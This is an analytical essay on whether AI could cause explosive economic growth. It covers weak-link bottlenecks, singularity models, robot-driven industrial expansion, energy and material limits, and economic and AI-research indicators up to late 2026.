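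Clancy expects automation to be slow because of "a billion little bottlenecks". An AI system might have to learn a trade as slowly as a human apprentice if the work generates data no faster. Audiences still go to live concerts even though they can stay home and hear the best performances ever recorded. Clancy thinks no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but that there are a great many of them. Industries without bottlenecks may improve explosively, but then, as Baumol's argument predicts, their output may become too cheap to make up much of GDP. Assuming AI can do most human tasks, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

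*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model effectively assumes slow automation. Its parameters come from decades in which machines spread gradually, so it takes little account of AI's progress in the last few years. In the model, research improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would focus on the tasks holding them back. The model also leaves out digital workers, which investors could multiply at will to relieve the shortage of human labour directly.

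Clancy had already answered part of this. Firms have always had a strong reason to automate the most expensive human work, and they have spent more and more on research to do it, yet growth has not sped up and has even slowed slightly since 2000. The historical rate of 1.7% a year already includes that effort. Coey's point about digital workers is harder to answer from history, because no earlier machine could move from one kind of work to another as a person can. However, Coey does not offer a model, and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

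Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) identifies robots as the main point of disagreement. It predicts general-purpose robots about as capable as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Weak links such as energy would remain after that, but few would involve human labour, so the difficulty of replacing people would no longer matter. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect machines to need several more decades before they can do work like rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

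The evidence for fast automation comes mostly from computer work. Tadepalli's estimate for AI research implies that better software alone shrinks the share of tasks only people can do at a continuous rate of 1.16 a year, almost 70 times the historical rate for American business. Bayesian Investor claims that similar progress will extend to physical tasks, but cites only a few demonstrations of robot dexterity. Unless robots follow soon, physical work and care would become the weak links, and growth would depend on how fast machines took over those tasks, however capable AI was at computer work.

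### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth within a few years. But they object that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold in practice for growth to reach double digits.

1. **Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.** This is the speed condition again.
2. **People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** If they spend their extra income on scarce physical goods, or on services they want from another person, the automated part of the economy shrinks as a share of GDP.
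3. **Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** Erdil and Besiroglu raised a similar difficulty, since machine workers do not consume anything.
4. **AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.**
5. **AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.**

The first two conditions are where weak links matter, and they are the strongest part of the argument. But requiring all five to hold is too strict. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for cheap machine workers, growth becomes explosive without any technological progress. In Jones's faster simulation, growth reaches 13% by 2040 while people still do some of the tasks. Double-digit growth could come from very cheap machine workers or from very rapid technological progress, and an economy with plenty of one would need less of the other.

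The assumption about cyberattacks reflects a danger that Jones also stresses. An economy full of weak links gains slowly from AI because most of the links have to improve before output rises much. But damage to a single link can be very harmful, and someone could use an AI system that is superhuman at programming to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This could happen before machines can do physical work such as plumbing, so the risks could arrive quickly even if weak links keep growth modest.

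Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, though people who hear a forecast of 5% may find it disappointing. At 16.6% a year, income rises tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. Moll and Imas suspect that most people's estimates of how much richer their country will be in 15 years would imply much lower growth than they would predict directly. They consider average growth of 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years. For the average to be higher, they note, growth would have to climb from today's 2% to above that average in the later years.

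The exercise is a useful check on casual forecasts, since a tenfold rise in income means ten times as much of things people want to buy. It is weaker evidence about what is possible, because American output per person has grown about thirtyfold since 1820, and few people at the time would have considered that a reasonable answer either.

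## What would slow or end explosive growth?

Even if machines took over every weak link, growth could not accelerate forever. Each cycle of a feedback loop takes some minimum time, which caps the growth rate. Energy, materials and the planet's ability to shed heat also limit the size of the economy. But estimates for a fully automated economy put the maximum growth rate well above 30% a year, and the limits on size would allow output to grow at least tenfold and perhaps thousands of times.

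### Growth in steps

The equation dA/dt = k × A^p assumes continuous feedback, with every small improvement in AI immediately speeding up the next. In practice, a better AI system speeds up research only after somebody has built it. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a singularity.

Suppose an AI system's ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. In the continuous equation, ability goes to infinity after exactly one year. If improvement instead comes in yearly generations, each adding the square of the previous ability, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in year five. This growth is faster than any exponential, but there is no singularity, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

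A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many parts. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the condition, since they add up to two years. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first hundred generations take about 5 years, the first million take about 14, and the total has no limit. There is then no singularity, however much each generation improves on the last.

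If the Zeno condition does hold, the improvements can be small. Adding the same amount each time is enough, because infinitely many equal steps add up to infinity. Ord's theorem requires only that the generation times have a finite sum and that the improvements add up to infinity.

### Solomonoff's four years

Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose AI does all the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … is 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

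If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings happen on the same dates as they would without that limit, but later ones are delayed.

| Years elapsed | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | | 512 times |
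| 6 | | 8,192 times |

A minimum doubling time removes the singularity and makes growth exponential. Speed would still rise sixteenfold a year with a three-month minimum, and double each year with a one-year minimum.

In Solomonoff's model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), lower spending delays the singularity. The model uses continuous equations in which the cost of computing at first halves every four years. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much AI research capacity as that of the whole human computer science community, the model goes to infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Solomonoff did not take the infinities literally, but thought a hundredfold increase in research capacity was very likely within the 11 years.

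Hans Moravec later explored how weak the feedback could be and still produce a singularity. In one version of the model in Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, growth is exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, and reaches a singularity if it rises with the square of knowledge. The result is similar if machines improve in separate generations. There is no singularity if speed rises in proportion to the generation number, but if it rises with the square of that number, infinitely many generations take only about 1.6 times as long as the first.

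Even a very small change to a growth equation can determine whether it produces a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found an equation with double exponential growth and no singularity, but squaring a single logarithm in it brought the singularity back. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to detect such a difference. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an approaching singularity unless researchers already know the form of the equation.

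### What sets the minimum

AI development contains many loops of very different lengths. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better method for the main training run takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because a better scaffold can only do so much for an unchanged model.

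Developers could shorten the longer loops. If AI made each training run a little faster, the next generation would arrive sooner, a possibility that Eth and Davidson have explored. But training will always take some time, and so will the experiments researchers use to decide what to train, even if they have all the compute they need. Governments could also set a minimum time between generations by requiring pauses.

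On this view, AI progress in an intelligence explosion would begin as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as machines shortened the loop, and settle into a much faster exponential once the loop could get no shorter. It would later level off as AI approached some ceiling. Ord considers this path quite plausible if an explosion happens, but he told Wiblin (2026) that AI improving itself probably won't cause one.

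### How fast could factories copy themselves?

Feedback loops are slower in physical industry than in software, but robots might pay for themselves quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, estimates that a $100,000 humanoid robot working almost around the clock could earn enough in six months to buy another. The number of robots could then double twice a year, or faster if outside investors paid for more.

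But robots need factories, mines and power stations, which have to multiply too. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast the whole system could grow. The calculation combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on the buildings and equipment each industry needs. If machines do all the work, the economy can put all its output into making more machines. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann then gives the fastest rate at which every part of the economy can expand together.

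With 2017 production methods, doubling would take about a year. The posts behind the article also cover partial reinvestment and better production methods.

| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, factories run at emergency levels | 14 months |
| All output reinvested, factories run around the clock | 9 months |
| Part of output consumed | 15–26 months |
| All output reinvested, production redesigned around robots | 4–8 months |

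These figures assume that AI can already do all human work and that a robot body costs $30,000. The robot's price has little effect on growth because most of the capital is in other equipment and structures, which the economy would have to build anyway. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds that even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in just over two years.

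The shortest doubling times come mainly from using less capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need, and replaces durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. It also considers reviving old production methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which would be an advantage if robot labour were nearly free.

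Today's economy could not start growing at these rates immediately because it makes a lot of consumer goods and services but, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* points out, too little machinery and metal. Binder expects total output to take several years to double after AI can do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again two years later.

Construction time is the industrial version of generation time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Robots working day and night could speed this up, but concrete still has to cure, and a new chip factory needs months of adjustment before most of its chips work. Part 3 gives a simple formula for the effect of such delays. If a unit of capital produces c units of new capital a year, and each takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate g is:

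g = c × e^(−g × τ)

When the delay is short compared with the doubling time, growth is close to c. When it is long, making capital more productive has little effect, because most of the wait is for construction. The formula gives these doubling times:

| New capital per unit of capital each year | No delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6 weeks |

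Making capital a hundred times as productive speeds up growth a hundredfold if there is no delay, but only about eightfold if there is a six-month delay.

Chip factories may be the most serious delay that these estimates understate. A reader of Part 1 suggested that chip production could become the main bottleneck because it is complex and slow to expand, and much more spending might not fully make up for that, though the reader still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that building more factories at once can compensate for slow construction, but acknowledged not having studied the question in detail. The reply is reasonable for an economy that has already adapted to rapid growth, but less convincing for the early years, when there would be few suppliers of the most specialised equipment.

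Much faster doubling may be physically possible. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that fruit flies can copy a brain and a miniature "robot" in about a week. This shows that complicated machines can reproduce quickly, but a fly feeds on sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, while a self-copying industry would have to start from ore and rock.

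### Energy, heat and land

If the economy's energy use keeps growing, it will reach a physical limit. People use roughly 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold.

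Solar panels that turn a fifth of sunlight into electricity would supply roughly ten times today's energy use if they covered 1% of the Earth's surface, an area equal to about a thirtieth of its land. A 3,000-fold increase in energy use would require much more efficient panels on nearly the whole planet, including the oceans, and would leave little room for anything else.

Nuclear power needs far less land, but almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) points out that fossil fuels and nuclear fusion add heat to what the Earth already receives from the Sun. It therefore defines a "Kelvin limit", at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so warming the surface from today's average of 288 kelvin to 373 would take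 about 11,000 times today's energy use.

Serious damage would come much earlier. By the same rule, 3 °C of warming takes extra heat equal to 4% of absorbed sunlight, or about 250 times today's energy use. Effects such as additional water vapour would amplify the warming, so the energy use needed to cause it is lower.

If each unit of output keeps using as much energy as it does today, the number of years of growth below each ceiling is:

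| Energy use compared with today | 3% growth | 30% growth | 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (solar panels on 1% of the Earth) | 78 years | 9 years | 3 years |
| 250 times (3 °C of warming from waste heat) | 187 years | 21 years | 8 years |
| 3,000 times (estimated limit of solar power on Earth) | 271 years | 31 years | 12 years |
| 6,000 times (all the sunlight the Earth absorbs) | 294 years | 33 years | 13 years |
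| 19 trillion times (all the Sun's output) | 1,034 years | 117 years | 44 years |

Balbi and Lingam (2024) reach a similar result in *Waste Heat and Habitability* by modelling Earth-like planets. They find that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, such a planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from its star or from fuels. At the same growth rate, the simple calculation above gives 935 years until the Earth's surface boils.

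Greater energy efficiency postpones these dates, but if growth is explosive, efficiency has to improve very quickly to make much difference. If energy per unit of output fell by 2% a year, an economy growing at 3% would take 856 years to reach the 3,000-fold limit instead of 271. An economy growing at 30% would reach it less than three years later than it otherwise would. A one-off tenfold improvement in efficiency would add 78 years at 3% growth and 9 years at 30%.

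If energy per unit of output fell as fast as output grew, energy use would stay constant and the economy would never reach the energy ceiling. Computing could come close to this for a long time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule and that conventional computing could in principle reach 3 × 10^19, a three-million-fold improvement. Smelting metal and moving heavy goods have much less room for improvement, so an economy that grew mainly by building more factories would reach the ceiling sooner than one that grew mainly by computing.

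### Materials

Mining is only about 1% of American output, so the economy could absorb large increases in mining costs. Iron and aluminium ores are abundant enough for an economy ten times as large as today's, but building enough capital for even a fourfold expansion would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder estimates that switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

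Copper is a harder case. The average ore mined in 1900 was about 2% copper, and today's is about 0.5%. *Part 1* estimates that by the time the economy was ten times larger, it would have needed more than 5 billion tonnes of copper in total, close to the 5–6 billion tonnes that geologists think exist in usable deposits. It also estimates that miners would then be digging ore with only 0.15% copper. At around 0.1%, the remaining copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

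Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though cables and motors would be somewhat bulkier, so a copper shortage would probably raise costs without stopping growth. But the mineral estimates extend only to an economy ten times today's size, and an economy that doubled every year would reach that size in little more than three years. The estimates are therefore good evidence that minerals would not prevent the first few doublings, but weak evidence about whether they would prevent a tenth.

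### Ceilings for AI

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also estimate how far AI itself could improve before reaching physical limits. They measure progress by effective compute, which is the amount of computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

- Better software could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10^13.
- Better chips could add a factor of about 10^6.
- Making more chips, with energy captured on Earth, could add a factor of about 10^5.

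The software estimate is the least certain. It starts from a projected future model trained with about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. If AI can learn as efficiently as the brain, there is room for a 10^5-fold improvement. Brains also learn from poor data and must satisfy biological constraints, which by the paper's guess leaves room for another factor of between 10^4 and 10^12. The total therefore ranges from 10^9 to 10^17, and 10^13 is just the middle of the range.

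AI could stall far below these limits. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible AI, and that some skills may depend on information that is missing from all available training data. AI progress might also end if the starting system is not good enough to find the next improvement.

Some measures of AI ability could go to infinity even as AI levelled off. For example, a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean that a model could complete any task of the kind METR tests, however long, but the model could still lack creativity or learn slowly from new examples.

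### How much growth comes before the ceiling?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that growth will level off for economic reasons long before it reaches physical limits. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits can keep making more pizza, but eventually people want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza don't necessarily help with those. The essay predicts that AI will spread through the economy in a series of S-curves that together speed up growth only temporarily, and argues that 30% growth is unlikely to last.

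People's wants probably limit demand for any single product, but the limit for all products combined is much higher. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At 30% growth a year, output would increase tenfold in about nine years, so such growth could be temporary, as the essay describes, and still transform the world economy.

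A ceiling on output also has little effect on growth until output gets close to it. Suppose output follows a logistic curve, starts growing at 30% a year, and can never exceed 3,000 times its present level. When output has risen a hundredfold, after about 18 years, it is still growing at 29% a year. The growth rate halves only when output reaches 1,500 times its present level.

Growth that eventually levels off may still be too fast for institutions to respond in time. Ord gives the example of AI that makes AI research ten times as fast and never accelerates it any further. There would be no singularity, and the curve would have the same shape as before, but every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

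## What do measurements up to late 2026 show?

By late 2026, AI companies' spending and revenue were growing much faster than 30% a year, and AI was doing a rapidly rising share of their research. It had also solved dozens of well-known problems in mathematics. But the American economy was growing by a little over 2% a year, no faster than usual. This could be the beginning of explosive growth, or it could be a boom in one industry whose wider effects will stay small because of weak links.

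### Output and productivity

If growth were becoming explosive, GDP growth would rise above its modern range and keep rising, whereas if AI's effects were modest, it would stay near 2% or perhaps reach 5%. American GDP grew 1.1% in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of 4.3% a year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

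The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but one fast quarter is weak evidence of accelerating growth. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows rates of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.5% and 2.2% in the next two quarters. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was therefore about 2.3% higher than a year earlier, close to the growth of about 2% over the course of 2025. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an early estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter of 2026.

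Revisions to these figures are as large as any effect AI could plausibly have had so far. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5% and later at 2.2%. The third-quarter estimate rose from 3.4% to 4.3%. Much of the upward revision to investment was in software, and IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that this mainly reflected new data on prices. Statisticians divide firms' spending on software by a price index to estimate the quantity bought, so if AI makes software much cheaper or better, measured growth will depend heavily on how well the index captures the change.

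Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, should show a broad and lasting acceleration if AI is transforming production. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, gives these growth rates for American businesses outside farming:

| Period | Annual productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
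| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate | 4.9% |

Labour productivity has recovered from a slow decade but is growing only slightly faster than its long-run average. Over the latest year, it rose by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. Unlike TFP, labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so building data centres could increase it without any improvement in technology.

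Workers' pay fell to 52.7% of business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. We would expect the share to fall if machines were replacing workers, but higher profit margins could also lower it. Nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose 18.7% over the year.

### Investment, revenue and jobs

The economic feedback loop can produce explosive growth only if AI investment keeps growing much faster than output and AI revenue eventually pays for it. If weak links keep returns low, investment should level off or fall.

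Investment is growing fast enough. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The company plans for 2026 listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) total as much as $740 billion, about 80% more. That is more than 2% of American GDP, although some of it will be spent abroad or on things other than AI.

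There is no official figure for AI's share of economic growth. The closest categories are computers and software. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the quarter, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. In the revised figures, business investment as a whole grew at 16.1%. It makes up about a seventh of GDP, so it added roughly two percentage points to growth, or about half the total.

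AI's contribution must have been smaller, because firms also invest in many other things and import much of their AI hardware. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, puts the combined effect of exports and imports at −3.2 percentage points in that quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, also reports a surge in imports of computer chips. Much of the extra production that US data centres require takes place in Asia.

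Revenue is also growing quickly, though from a much lower level. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, but even the slower rate would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

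These figures leave out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and they include money that customers might otherwise have spent on other software. They also show that AI does not yet pay for its own expansion, so the feedback loop currently depends on investors' willingness to wait for returns. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more than their businesses bring in.

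Employment is harder to interpret. In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts (described in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms not hiring rather than from layoffs, and the report mentions AI as a possible cause.

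The missing jobs amount to about 1% of American employment, and the decline began when AI could do far less office work than it can now, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even a larger fall would not show that growth was becoming explosive, because machines could take over office work in either scenario. In the explosive one, output would also grow much faster as office jobs disappeared. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) suggests that rising productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, but the yearly productivity figures are still ordinary.

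### How much research does AI do?

A software intelligence explosion would require AI to take over research quickly and software to improve faster without more chips. If research has weak links, AI could take over many tasks while the remaining tasks or a shortage of compute for experiments still held back progress. AI companies mostly publish evidence about how much work AI does, not how much faster software improves as a result.

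OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, equivalent to about $600,000 over a working year.

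The sample consists of tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers assigned harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI had reported in September that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues caution that this is not a measure of effective research labour. OpenAI noted in the same report that its compute had also grown and that people still had to steer the work.

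In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The share led by people therefore fell from over 99% to 74% in six months. At that rate, it would halve about every 14 months, compared with every 41 years for the human share of tasks in American business.

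That comparison makes the change look more certain than it is. The estimate covers only two dates, it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The change's immediate effect could also be limited. If AI could do exactly 26% of research tasks alone, and tasks were as hard to substitute for one another as Tadepalli assumes, even unlimited AI labour could multiply research output by only about 2.2. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports that engineers contribute over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, but that doesn't mean research is 45 times as fast, since writing code is only one of its tasks.

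Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) test something closer to scientific judgement in *TasteVal*, which gives AI models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in programming skill could not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

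The result matters because compute for experiments may be the main obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. If an AI system learns twice as much from each experiment, the effect is the same as doubling the number of chips for experiments. But people had already chosen the eight problems, and we may learn little about training the largest models from experiments small enough for such a test. There is also presumably a limit to how much anyone can learn from one experiment, so the three-month doubling time cannot last indefinitely.

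### Mathematics and ordinary work

AI has progressed very quickly in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in six months of 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. That pace is about 16 times the previous record of four in a year. Counterexamples, which are often easier to search for than proofs, made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

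On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a single unreleased model. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and it solved or made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, as the Xena Project notes in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

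AI did much worse in a test of ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

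In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. The one partial exception was the analysis of a data centre, which two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

The two results are compatible because failed attempts matter little in mathematics. Someone can give AI 4,000 problems, have a computer check many of the proofs, and keep the 9% that succeed. An employer who asks for one report needs that report to be good, and no program can check whether it has identified the right finding. A model that rates its own mistakes above better work cannot easily do this check either. However, Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, and an average of 82% suggests that the best model is already close to the standard on some of them.

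### Why hasn't GDP growth jumped too?

The mathematics would add little to measured GDP even if its eventual benefits were enormous. National accounts generally value research at its cost, so a proof that takes a computer an afternoon adds less to GDP than one that takes a professor ten years. New theorems also take time to affect production. Companies need time to adopt AI, and the models that produced the 2026 results are only months old.

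AI is also a very small part of the economy. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about 0.2% of American GDP. If an industry made up 0.25% of an economy and doubled its output every year while everything else grew by 2%, the whole economy would grow as follows at constant prices.

| Year | Industry's share at the start of the year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
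| 3 | 1% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 12% | 14% |
| 9 | 35% | 37% |

Growth stays below 3% for the first three years, well within the range of recent quarterly US growth rates. It becomes explosive in the ninth year, even though the industry's own growth rate never rises.

Weak links could produce the same early figures but a very different outcome. The industry's share of spending might stop rising, as the share spent on computers did, and total growth would then stay modest however quickly the industry expanded. Current GDP figures therefore rule out little beyond explosive growth that has already begun, although they count against the most extreme timelines, such as the default run of Epoch AI's GATE model, which projects 23% world growth in 2027.

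### How much data would reveal an acceleration?

Hyperbolic growth looks exponential at first because most of the increase in its growth rate comes near the end. The growth rate equals the starting rate divided by the fraction of the original time to the singularity that remains. If an economy started at 2% growth, then a quarter of the way to the singularity it would be growing at only 2.7%, a change smaller than the ordinary swings in quarterly GDP growth.

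Random timing makes the early acceleration even harder to see. Li and colleagues model AI progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at irregular intervals. The average interval stays the same if progress is exponential, but shrinks slightly with each improvement if progress is hyperbolic. With their illustrative feedback exponent of 1.39, a 1% improvement in capability makes later improvements arrive about 0.4% more often, a change too small to notice from one or two intervals.

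They then calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to distinguish the two patterns with at most a 5% chance of error either way. This observer knows when every improvement arrived, the normal rate of progress and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. The times below assume a starting pace equivalent to doubling every four and a half months.

| Effect of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until detection | Average time then left before the singularity |
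|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 25 months | 0.3 months |

An observer gets more warning of acceleration when progress comes in small improvements, even though detecting it takes many more of them. Small improvements arrive more often, and the effect on the intervals between them accumulates, so the hundredth interval is much more informative than the second. If improvements are an eighth as large, the observer needs only about four times as many. But if progress comes in a few large jumps, such as doublings, the observer needs nine of them to detect the acceleration, and by then capability has grown 512-fold.

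Real observers have much less information. Li and colleagues' analysis suggests that an observer who didn't know the normal rate of progress would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. The test also lets the observer decide only once. An observer who checked after every improvement would raise more false alarms unless they used a stricter standard.

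It isn't clear what counts as one advance. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were not 722 independent advances, and a new AI model may combine hundreds of small improvements. METR's time horizon measures capability directly, which avoids this problem, but nine doublings at its recent pace take more than three years.

Even if we detected hyperbolic growth, the timing of a singularity would still be very uncertain. Li and colleagues fit a probability distribution to a published range for the returns to research (0.73 to 2.09). In this illustration, the returns exceed 1 in 74% of cases. Among those cases, the median time to a singularity is 17 months, but the time is more than five years in 15% of them and more than ten years in 7%. The long times occur when returns are barely above 1, which is also when acceleration is hardest to detect.

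### Which indicators would separate the hypotheses soonest?

The most useful early measurement would be how quickly AI software becomes more efficient at a fixed set of tasks. This rate is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model of a software intelligence explosion. A company could measure it every month by recording how much compute its latest system needs to do the same research tasks equally well. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures above don't measure this rate, and Tadepalli notes that there is no agreed measure of how far AI has automated its own research.

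The company would also have to publish how much compute it used for research, because tripling its chips could by itself speed up progress. If efficiency growth kept rising while research compute stayed about the same, that would be strong evidence that the technological feedback loop could sustain itself. A controlled trial that gave similar research teams equal compute but different amounts of AI help could provide an answer sooner. If the teams with much more AI help made little extra progress, experiments or human judgement would probably be the bottleneck.

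Repeated tests like Epoch's would show how fast the share of work that needs people is shrinking in the wider economy, particularly if they included physical jobs. Growth near 30% a year could require that share to halve about every four years across the whole economy, so halving every 14 months inside one AI company is far too little for such growth if construction and nursing hardly change.

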